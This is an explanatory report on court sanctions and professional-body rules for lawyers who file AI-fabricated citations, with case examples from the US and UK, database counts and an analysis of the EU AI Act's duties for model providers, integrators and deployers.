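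*Lacey v. State Farm* is the clearest case of a collective failure. A lawyer at one firm used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini to prepare an outline, then sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who built it into a brief. Nobody checked it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. The special master, a former judge managing part of the case for the court, discovered the problem when he looked up some of the authorities he had found persuasive. After he raised it, the lawyers filed a revised brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors. He found that the lawyers had collectively acted in a manner "tantamount to bad faith" and ordered the firms to pay.

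### The English powers

English judges have no Rule 11, but they can impose a similar range of penalties. They can criticise a lawyer publicly, refer the lawyer to a regulator or make a "wasted costs" order. Such an order makes the lawyer personally pay legal costs that result from "improper, unreasonable or negligent" conduct. The judge can make one without finding bad faith.

Contempt of court is much more serious and can lead to prison. A lawyer is in contempt only if they knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. A judge can also refer a lawyer to the police. Deliberately putting false material before a court to interfere with justice can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

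The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court considered two cases together. In the first, a very junior barrister cited five cases that did not exist in a housing claim against a London council. When the council's lawyers asked about the cases, the law centre representing the claimant dismissed the problem as cosmetic. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs.

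The barrister denied using AI to write the document, but the High Court did not believe her. It reasoned that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and falsely denied it, and that either would meet the threshold for contempt proceedings. It decided against starting them, partly because she was so inexperienced and questions remained about the people who had trained and supervised her. It referred her to the barristers' regulator and the law centre's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

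In the second case, a man sued a bank for about £89 million. His solicitor filed documents with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on his client for legal research, and it referred the solicitor to the SRA too. It also warned the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms that in future cases it would ask what they had done to prevent such errors.

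### How many cases, and how large are the fines?

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, maintains the most widely used list of court decisions about AI fabrications. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026) downloaded the list on 12 October, when it contained 1,492 US entries, and counted:

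| US entries in Charlotin's database | Number |
|---|---|
| Self-represented people | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year: 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 to October | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Lawyer entries marked as a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyer entries with a payment of more than $1 | 158 |
| Median payment in those 158 entries | $3,000 |
| Payments of $5,000 or more | 69 |

Only about 27% of the lawyer entries record a payment, and many of the rest end with a warning. The median also covers both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees, which can be far larger. The largest US entry involving a lawyer is *Couvrette*, at $110,204.38 over two orders. The December 2025 order imposed fines of $500 for each of 15 fake cases and $1,000 for each of eight fake quotations, a total of $15,500. The March 2026 order added $94,704.38 in legal fees, or 86% of the combined amount.

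Oregon's state appeals court uses the same schedule of penalties but does not always impose the full amount. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (2026), the penalty for 15 fake cases and nine fake quotations would have been at least $16,500. The court limited it to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had introduced new procedures.

The number of disciplinary referrals is harder to establish. The nearest figure is the 116 "professional sanctions", about one in five lawyer entries, but that category isn't limited to referrals. In Vaquill's own list of 19 matters, eight ended with the court sending its decision to a disciplinary body or asking a chief judge to consider discipline. The list is a selection of cases with penalties, so the usual rate is probably lower. A referral only starts a process whose outcome depends on the professional body's own rules, and most of these orders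 are too recent for the result to be known.

Few of the penalties end careers. A Colorado disciplinary judge suspended the lawyer in *People v. Crabill* (2023) for a year and a day, but the lawyer had to serve only 90 days if he completed probation. He had noticed the fake cases before a hearing, told nobody, and then blamed an intern. In February 2026 a federal judge in Ohio held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline, according to Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026).

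The British figures are much smaller. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classed 64 of his 100 entries as involving people or companies without lawyers, a group that includes lawyers representing themselves. Another 18 involved lawyers or law-firm teams, and the remaining 18 were mixed or unclear. Some entries are only suspected AI errors.

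None of these figures is an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and he explains that the number of fake citations is necessarily larger. The database misses fakes that nobody notices and those that a judge notices but doesn't mention. US cases are easier to find than most others. Some cases may also be counted twice. An early 2026 copy of the database has two entries from the same Maryland court on the same day, apparently for one case under two spellings.

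The count has fallen during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are to compare the cases with. The fall could also mean that errors have become harder to notice. The models in the Colombian test cited real provisions that did not support the claim far more often than provisions that did not exist, and a judge has to read the source to notice the unsupported citations.

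### What happens to the client and the opponent

Under Rule 11, courts cannot fine a client who has a lawyer for bad legal arguments, since clients cannot be expected to know the law, but the client's case can still suffer. In *Couvrette*, the judge dismissed the claims "with prejudice", which means the client cannot bring them again. In *Prososki v. Regan* (2026), the Nebraska Supreme Court struck out the brief and dismissed a divorce appeal. In *Lacey*, the client lost a request for evidence. The parties in *Withers* lost their lawyers, so each had to find and pay new ones.

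Other clients lose nothing, or would have lost anyway. Castel dismissed Mata's claim because Mata had sued too late, which had nothing to do with ChatGPT. In *Fletcher*, the appeal challenged a fee sanction against a trial lawyer, and the Fifth Circuit set that sanction aside before it fined the lawyer who wrote the flawed brief. Judges often order lawyers to send the sanctions decision to their clients, as in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), so that the clients learn what happened and can consider a claim against the lawyer.

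Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for fakes, and they found them in *Mata*, *Leiske* and *Doiban*. Courts can award them fees for that work, but may not if they miss the fakes. In *Noland*, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it, run the result through other AI tools to check for errors and filed it without reading it. The California Court of Appeal fined him $10,000, payable to the court. It awarded nothing to the other side, whose lawyers had not reported the fabrications and apparently did not know about them until the court raised the issue.

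A Minnesota trial court was more critical in *Nuvola v. Wright*. According to the ABA Journal, the court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, and said that responding to an argument includes a basic check of the cases it cites. It imposed no sanction on him because he had not cited any fake cases himself. Lawyers who fail to check the other side's citations therefore risk criticism and the loss of their costs, but courts still penalize the side that filed the document.

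### When the judge's own order is wrong

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* notes that judges and their clerks are also getting caught with AI errors. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained such errors. Julien Neals's opinion in New Jersey, which refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, contained false quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi, which temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes, named people who were not parties and quoted words that were not in the law. Lawyers pointed out the errors in both cases.

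That October, Senator Chuck Grassley published letters in which the judges explained what had happened. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, and a clerk had used Perplexity to help draft Wingate's order. Both said the documents had gone out before the usual review, and both tightened their procedures. Neither paid a fine. Rule 11 applies to people who submit documents to a court, so the remedies for a judge's mistake are a correction, an appeal or a complaint about judicial misconduct.

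A lawyer's fabricated citations can also end up in a judge's order. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed an order that a lawyer had prepared in a divorce case, and the order relied on two cases that did not exist. The Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The trial judge, who had failed to check the citations, received no penalty. Charlotin's database includes a January 2026 decision of India's Andhra Pradesh High Court about four fabricated cases. It records a judge as the AI user and lists no sanction.

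The US courts have since issued guidance that judges, too, must verify AI output. Lawyers and judges still face very different consequences for citing fake cases. The harm done cannot explain the difference, because a fake case in an order has already affected the parties, while one in a brief might mislead a judge.

### Have courts penalised the AI companies?

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have penalised a model provider or an integrator for a fabricated citation. The available lists can't rule it out, because Vaquill's tracker includes only lawyers and Charlotin's database records who used the AI tool, not who made it. But such a penalty against OpenAI or Thomson Reuters would have been major news.

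Courts are unlikely to punish the company behind the AI tool because their powers to impose sanctions don't easily reach it. Rule 11 applies to lawyers, law firms and parties, and the company is usually none of these. It doesn't sign or submit anything to the court. A judge could try to sanction the company under the court's inherent powers, but would generally need evidence of bad faith towards the court, which is hard to find when the company doesn't know the case exists.

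Judges have also refused to treat specialist legal products as safe sources. The lawyer in *Farris* had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit warned that a product from a well-regarded legal publisher can carry the same risk. In the Lifetime Well case, the eight fake citations came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to a description quoted in Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). The lawyer paid the sanction, and the tool's maker was not before the court.

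Often the judge does not know which company's tool produced the fake citation. In 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries, or 79%, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. A judge can decide whether a lawyer checked a citation without finding out why the software produced it, so judges rarely examine in these orders whether the integrator could have blocked the fake with a simple database search.

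## What do professional bodies require of a lawyer or accountant who uses AI?

Professional bodies regulate a lawyer's advice as well as court filings, and they can discipline a lawyer for bad advice even if nobody has gone to court. Courts deal only with documents that someone files, and most AI summaries never reach a judge. In the late-filing example, the bank received the wrong deadline as ordinary advice.

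In the United States, each state has its own conduct rules for lawyers. Most follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body. Formal Opinion 512, which the ABA's ethics committee published in July 2024, explains how the Model Rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state bars have built on it. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (Formal Opinion 2026-01) relies on it for the principle that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work, whatever tools they use. According to Internet for Lawyers, California updated its guidance in May 2026 to cover "agentic" AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

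England has separate regulators for its two main kinds of lawyer. The Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026) applies to barristers and took effect in May. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA)'s *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice to solicitors and their firms, followed in August. Both regulators apply existing duties to the new tools, and the SRA warns that anyone who disregards its notice risks disciplinary action.

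### What a lawyer has to know about a tool

Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent, and an official comment extends this to understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Under Opinion 512, lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and cannot do, though they don't have to be AI experts. They can get this understanding from a colleague or an outside expert, and they must keep it up to date.

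The Bar Standards Board (BSB) goes further, saying that a barrister should understand how the developer created and trained a tool, including any limits on the dates or jurisdictions covered, and how reliable its answers are. The BSB also says that barristers who never use AI should know enough to spot likely errors in an opponent's AI-written argument. In *Noland*, for example, the lawyers who missed their opponent's fabricated quotations received nothing for their costs.

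Some of this information is hard to get. An integrator can tell a barrister which law reports its product searches, which countries they cover and how often it updates them, but it may know very little about the training data of the underlying foundation model. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, took a more realistic view in its September 2025 guide. It accepted that solicitors don't need to fully understand how a tool works, but advised them to assess the evidence and benchmarks behind the vendor's claims. Even benchmarks can mislead, because vendors in the Vals AI tests, for example, could withdraw before the results were published.

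European bars are also concerned about independence. The *Guide on the use of generative AI by lawyers* (2025), from the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE), covers bias as well as invented sources. Hamburg's bar, RAK Hamburg, explains in a German summary of the guide that lawyers who adopt biased output without questioning it no longer give objective advice. The CCBE also fears that reliance on a few dominant suppliers could threaten the profession's independence and its power to govern itself. Individual lawyers can do little to reduce this second risk.

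### How much checking is enough?

Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task. The ABA committee gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts. The lawyer need not read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set, compared with a manual review, showed that the tool was accurate.

Even if a small test finds no errors, many may remain. Suppose a lawyer has AI summaries of 1,000 similar contracts, checks 50 chosen at random and finds no errors. If the tool gets a proportion p of summaries wrong, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. The lawyer can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5.8%, but that would still allow about 55 wrong summaries among the other 950. Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would lower the limit to about 1%.

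Fifty-five errors may be acceptable in a first sort of the contracts but disastrous if each contract contains a deadline. The test also goes out of date when the integrator changes the model. Liu and colleagues found that a default ChatGPT model from 2025 fabricated citations more often than one from 2024.

The SRA takes a similar approach to supervising people. A supervisor may need some awareness of every file in high-risk work, while a small sample may be enough for standardised, low-risk work. The sample should include work that the junior person did not ask the supervisor to look at. That condition would suit AI well, because AI often gives no warning that an answer is wrong. But the SRA wrote it for staff, and in its short passage on AI it requires only "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement".

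The BSB is stricter and says barristers should not put AI output into their work without independently verifying that it is accurate and appropriate. It sorts risks into low, medium and high, based on the purpose of the work, how the barrister uses the tool, and the technology itself. Automatic meeting reminders are likely to be low risk, legal research medium, and court submissions high. The rating affects how many precautions a barrister needs and whether to use the tool at all, but it doesn't remove the duty to check. In Australia, the Law Society of NSW (2026) tells solicitors to "always thoroughly check" what a generative AI tool produces.

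The practical difference is small for court documents. Opinion 512 also requires lawyers to review the citations and legal analysis in AI output before they file it, and the Law Society's *Generative AI* calls for verifying every citation in the final version. The difference matters for low-stakes bulk work, where a lawyer who has to check all 1,000 summaries against the contracts saves little time by using AI. Many lawyers would probably ignore such a rule.

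### What a lawyer can take on trust from a specialist product

Opinion 512 accepts that a product designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives good reason to rely on its results. The BSB agrees that these products are likely to be more reliable than general ones, but tells barristers not to rely fully on vendors' assurances and to verify references and conclusions through "independent alternative sources". The Bar Council, which represents barristers, has amended its ethics guidance to make clear that the guidance covers AI software aimed specifically at lawyers.

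It seems reasonable for a lawyer to trust an established legal publisher for the wording of a rule, as lawyers have long trusted printed statute books. Trusting the publisher's AI to explain the rule is much riskier, because models in the Colombian test misused real provisions far more often than they made up fake ones.

In the late-filing example, the lawyer could have caught the mistake by reading the rule. Under the BSB's scheme, the job would probably be medium risk on every count, because the lawyer used a legal-specific tool to do research for a sophisticated client. Yet the mistake cost $500,000, so the rating is a poor guide to how much can depend on a single number. Opinion 512 wouldn't help the lawyer much, because even if the product had a good record, the rule was easy to check and the deadline was the main thing the bank needed to know.

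The lawyer would have a much better defence if they had opened the rule in the publisher's database and found an outdated version that gave banks 60 days, because they would have done what careful lawyers usually do. The BSB doesn't explain whether a publisher's database counts as independent of the same publisher's AI. For a deadline this important, the lawyer could avoid that doubt by checking the regulator's own website.

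### Misleading a court without meaning to

The state of mind needed to breach the duty of candour, or honesty towards the court, differs between legal systems. Model Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer from "knowingly" making a false statement to a court. Restrepo and colleagues therefore treat the first, unnoticed filing of a fake case as a failure of competence and diligence. It becomes a breach of candour if the lawyer keeps relying on the case after learning, or being strongly warned, that it is fake.

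English barristers must not mislead a court knowingly or recklessly, and the Bar Standards Board warns that relying on AI without ordinary legal research may be reckless. Solicitors face a stricter test, because in the Law Society's view they breach the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code if they mislead a court or client, even without deliberate dishonesty. Lawyers under different codes could therefore file the same unread AI draft and break different rules. The difference can affect the penalty, because disciplinary bodies generally treat deception more severely than carelessness.

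The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) expects solicitors to be sure that each case they cite is genuine, relevant and advances their argument, so citing a case that does not support the argument can also lead to discipline. In April 2026 the judge in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* referred two solicitors to the SRA over AI-assisted documents. Some of their citations were inaccurate, and some of the cases did not support the point or were about something else. The judge thought the evidence of deliberate deception was unlikely to be enough for contempt, but decided that a public admonishment would be too lenient.

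### Keeping the client's information confidential

A lawyer can ask a tool for a bank's filing deadline without revealing anything about the bank. But if banks with foreign branches have only 10 days to file, the lawyer has to tell the tool about the client's branches to get the right answer.

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type and might reveal it to others. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The SRA instead tells solicitors to make sure client data stays in a secure environment, that unauthorised outsiders cannot see it, and that the vendor keeps it no longer than necessary and does not train models on it without explicit authorisation.

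In a 2026 immigration case, the Upper Tribunal, a UK appeal body, reasoned that putting client letters into a tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain". That would breach confidentiality and could permanently destroy legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court. Strictly speaking, a chatbot company does not publish its users' conversations. The Solicitors Regulation Authority is more careful, saying that the risk depends on the provider's terms, settings and technical design, so a lawyer who hasn't read the terms has no basis for assuming that the information is safe.

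Barristers face an extra confidentiality risk because those who share offices, called chambers, often represent opposing sides in a case. The BSB warns that a custom AI assistant shared across chambers could allow one barrister to see or infer an opponent's confidential information. The CCBE's *Technical guide on the use of AI tools and models by lawyers* (2026) describes several ways to host AI, from running it on the firm's own premises to running a model the firm chooses on rented cloud computers. Private hosting gives the firm more control over its data but doesn't make the model's summaries more accurate.

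The BSB treats the use of AI as outsourcing, so a barrister's contract with an AI vendor must meet the same conditions as one with any other outside service. The BSB considers free public tools unlikely to meet them. The SRA's notice is far more specific about data than about accuracy, and does not require solicitors to ask an integrator for an error rate. Firms therefore have a stronger regulatory reason to ask vendors where data goes than how often summaries are wrong.

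### Telling the client and the court

None of these bodies requires lawyers to disclose every use of AI.

| Body | When to tell the client | When to tell the court |
|---|---|---|
| ABA, Opinion 512 | If the client asks, if the output will influence a significant decision, or if consent is needed to share information | If the court's rules or orders require it |
| BSB | If AI materially changes the nature or scope of the service, or who is legally responsible for it | If the court asks or its rules require it |
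| Law Society | Advisable to agree with the client whether and how to use it | No general rule; solicitors follow court guidance |

The BSB expects its test to cover barristers who make AI "an integral part" of their work, but not those who use it for minor edits. A lawyer who occasionally asks a tool for a deadline is somewhere in between. In the late-filing example, if the lawyer had warned the bank's compliance officer that the advice was based on an unchecked AI summary, the officer might have read the rule. The warning would not have excused the lawyer, since the BSB requires barristers to make clear that they remain ultimately responsible.

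Courts differ on whether lawyers should disclose their use of AI. Restrepo and colleagues report that the federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. Under guidance for judges in England and Wales, lawyers who use AI responsibly usually have no reason to mention it. The Bar Council agreed in April 2026 that the civil courts needed no new rules on lawyers' use of AI. A disclosure may prompt a judge to look more closely, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked the citations. If almost all lawyers come to use AI, judges will learn very little from these disclosures.

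### Charging for the work

Model Rule 1.5 requires reasonable fees, and Opinion 512 applies it to the time that AI saves. A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for the hours worked. If giving instructions to a tool takes 15 minutes and checking the draft takes 45, the lawyer can charge for one hour, even if the job used to take three. Lawyers generally may not charge clients for learning to use a tool that they will also use in other cases.

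Under hourly billing, the client pays for verification. With a fixed fee, each hour of checking reduces the firm's profit, so the firm has a financial reason to check less. The ABA committee's main concern about fixed fees, however, is that charging the old price may be unreasonable if AI has made the work much faster. The SRA's warning notice does not discuss fees.

### How responsibility reaches partners and firms

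Model Rule 5.1 requires a firm's partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the conduct rules. Rule 5.3 creates a similar duty for the work of nonlawyers, including outside services. Opinion 512 applies both rules to AI, so managers need to set a clear policy on permitted uses and supervisors need to see that staff are trained. Restrepo and colleagues add that staff should understand the risk of fabrication in particular.

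Under these rules, a partner is personally responsible for a junior lawyer's misconduct only if the partner ordered or approved it, or knew about it in time to prevent the harm but took no reasonable action. If a junior lawyer had sent the 60-day advice, a partner who had set and enforced sensible checking rules could probably avoid discipline.

The English wording is stricter. Solicitors who supervise others "remain accountable for the work carried out through them", although the SRA focuses its enforcement on serious breaches. The SRA also regulates firms directly, whereas most US states discipline only individual lawyers. An English firm must have effective systems for supervising its work, and its managers share responsibility for its compliance. A manager or employee acts as the firm's compliance officer and must take all reasonable steps to ensure it follows the rules.

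The SRA gives a fictional claims firm as an example of failed supervision. Twelve paralegals followed a fixed process, and some ignored new information that did not fit it. Their supervisor worked three days a week, came from a different area of law and discussed cases only when asked. In the example, the disciplinary tribunal fined the firm £30,000. A firm that let an AI tool follow the same process, with a lawyer available for questions, would have the same weakness, and the tool might ask fewer questions than the paralegals did.

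In another of the SRA's examples, a solicitor with three years' experience asks how to supervise an unauthorised colleague who has 20. The SRA answers that the solicitor remains responsible, however experienced the colleague is. The same reasoning applies to an AI tool that scores higher than lawyers in tests.

AI agents make supervision harder, because a supervisor may see only the result of many steps. An ABA task force has raised this problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability*. The BSB considers agents high risk for most of a barrister's work and urges "absolute caution". Oregon's bar is more permissive and lets firms use agents to talk to prospective clients, as long as lawyers understand how the agents work and protect confidential information, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents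 for Client Intake* (2026). The Law Society cites an April 2026 report that found no evidence of agentic AI in legal practice, which seems inconsistent with the existence of multi-step products such as CoCounsel Legal.

### What has happened to lawyers so far

Referrals are much easier to find than final disciplinary decisions. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted the referrals in the US entries of Charlotin's database.

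| US cases in Charlotin's database | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| Cases involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Disciplinary referrals | 59 | 21 |

The figures don't clearly support Langham's conclusion that judges have lost patience. If all the referrals concerned lawyers, the share of lawyers' cases that led to a referral fell from 28% to 8%. This may be because judges became more willing to impose penalties themselves or because the later cases were less serious, but the database can't show which.

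The Law Gazette reported that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) in England received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and that some investigations were still under way. They concern inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. Some firms report themselves. Pinsent Masons, a large international firm, gave a court references that AI had invented, then used AI to write an explanation that was also wrong. It has since referred itself to the SRA, according to Chambers and Partners' *What are the risks of using AI for law firms*.

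In August 2025, the legal regulator in the Australian state of Victoria restricted a solicitor's right to practise after he gave a family court a list of cases that did not exist. It did so even though the list came from an AI feature in legal practice software sold to lawyers. He could no longer run his own firm or handle clients' money, and he had to work under supervision for two years.

Courts have acted faster than professional bodies because they control who may appear before them. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit imposed six-month suspensions for repeated false denials as well as for the errors. These cases are little guide to how a disciplinary body would treat a lawyer who gave a client a wrong summary, admitted it and had never misled a court. A regulator is also much less likely to learn of that lawyer's mistake, because no judge or opponent reads the advice.

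### Accountants and auditors

Accountancy bodies put more emphasis on approving the tool before anyone uses it. The international code of ethics for accountants, as revised from December 2024, requires accountants to decide, before using a technology's output, whether doing so is appropriate for the purpose. Relevant factors include whether the tool has been tested for that purpose, how heavily they will rely on it and whether they can understand and explain it.

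The partner who leads an audit has overall responsibility for its quality, and the firm has a separate duty to provide suitable technology. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025. The guidance describes a hypothetical tool that picks out unusual entries in a company's accounts, and explains what a firm using it should document. Another experienced auditor must be able to understand from this record what the team did and why.

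An accountant who advised the bank on its filing deadline would therefore have to consider whether the tool was suitable for reading regulators' rules, as well as whether its answer was right. Legal regulators also encourage lawyers to assess their tools, but they rely more on lawyers checking each output. Testing a tool in advance is better for catching errors that a reader can easily miss, such as omitted exceptions, because the firm can ask questions it already knows the answers to. But testing works only if firms keep measuring the results, and when the FRC reviewed the largest UK audit firms in 2025, it found that they did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

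## What does the EU AI Act ask of the model provider, the integrator and the user?

Courts and professional bodies have power over lawyers, but they can't oblige a software company to document its product. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places duties on model providers and integrators as well as deployers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026, postponing some duties and rewriting others. The heaviest duties apply only to a list of high-risk uses, which does not include most of the summarising that lawyers and compliance officers do.

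### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

Under the Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. This covers both model providers such as OpenAI and integrators such as LexisNexis. The Act's term for an integrator is "downstream provider", which means a provider of an AI system that includes a model, whether the model is its own or another company's.

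The EU AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. This definition contains no number, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a threshold. A model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The leading foundation models far exceed this threshold.

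A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. This includes a lawyer who practises alone, but not an employed lawyer who uses the system at work. American judges usually punish the person who signed the filing, while the Act applies mainly to organisations. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so a New York law firm that advises a bank in Frankfurt can have duties under the Act.

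### What the model provider must document and pass on

Article 53 requires model providers to prepare two sets of documents. One is for regulators and includes how the company trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for it. The other set is for integrators, and Annex XII lists its minimum contents:

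- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can go into
- its acceptable use policy and licence
- its release date, architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, such as how much text it can take in at once
- the tools and instructions an integrator needs to build it into a product
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the company selected it

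The list does not include an error rate. Article 53 also requires, more generally, that the documents give integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. An integrator could argue that this includes how often the model invents citations. The model provider could answer that it can't measure the accuracy of legal products it has never seen, and the Act allows it to protect trade secrets.

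The law firm, which uses the integrator's product, has no right to these documents. The Bar Standards Board expects barristers to understand how their tools were trained, but Article 53 gives them only the public summary of the training content.

Providers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of any model that poses a systemic risk must also report serious incidents and must evaluate and reduce dangers such as loss of control, but a wrong filing deadline doesn't count as such a danger.

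### How a user can become a provider

Article 25 makes a distributor, a deployer or another third party take on a provider's duties for a high-risk AI system in three situations:

- **Rebranding:** it puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk. The parties can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification:** it makes a major change to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
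- **Change of purpose:** it gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A law firm that puts its own logo on an ordinary research tool takes on no duties under Article 25. If the firm pays a developer to build a tool and launches it under its own name, the firm is a provider under the basic definition, but has only light duties for that system.

A bank is most likely to become a provider unintentionally by changing what a system is used for. If it licenses a tool for summarising regulations and its loan department starts using it to judge whether applicants can repay, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system that it did not build and may not understand. The original provider then no longer has a provider's responsibilities for that system.

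Under the Omnibus, the original provider must give the new one enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and "failure modes", and allow targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. Sellers have an incentive to include this condition in their terms, and the bank could then have all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to meet them.

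Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component of it to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The amended text expressly includes AI models, and the exemption for free, open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models. An integrator that sells only to law firms has no right to such an agreement, since its product isn't high-risk. It gets the Annex XII documents and whatever else it can negotiate.

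### When changing a model makes someone its provider

An integrator may also change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen text such as judgments. Under the guidelines, as quoted by the news site PYMNTS, the integrator becomes the provider of the modified model only if there is "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

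Very few legal products are likely to come close. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, and one-third of that is 2 × 10^24. If a legal publisher fine-tunes all of the model's parameters on 10 billion tokens of judgments, it uses about 6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.1% of the original training compute. The publisher would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens to exceed the one-third threshold.

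Often the integrator does not know how much compute the original model took. The guidelines then use a fixed threshold that depends on whether that model poses a systemic risk, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. For models without systemic risk, the threshold is one-third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, still more than five times what the publisher used. Even an integrator that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

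In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson defended the threshold. Many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, the spokesperson said, and small modifications should not bring an undue burden. That is a sensible reason not to make a legal publisher document the whole of someone else's model.

But the compute used for a change is a poor measure of its effect on accuracy. The GDPR tests by Das and colleagues showed that an integrator can change a product's error rate just by changing the search method. That requires no further training of the model, so the integrator would remain a downstream provider, with no new duty to tell anyone about the effect.

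### Which uses are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the courts. For legal work, the most relevant entry is point 8(a), which covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to facts. For financial work, it is point 5(b), which covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish their credit score.

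In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on the list. Neither the draft nor the final version will be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, nevertheless calls the draft the most informative guide to how regulators will act.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, as shown by its instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. Human review of the output doesn't affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, although professional rules give such review far more weight. For example, a bank can't take a credit-scoring tool off the list by having a loan officer approve each result.

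Article 6(3) provides a way out for systems that are on the list but have little influence on the decision. A provider can rely on it if the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed, such as polishing the style of a finished judgment
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
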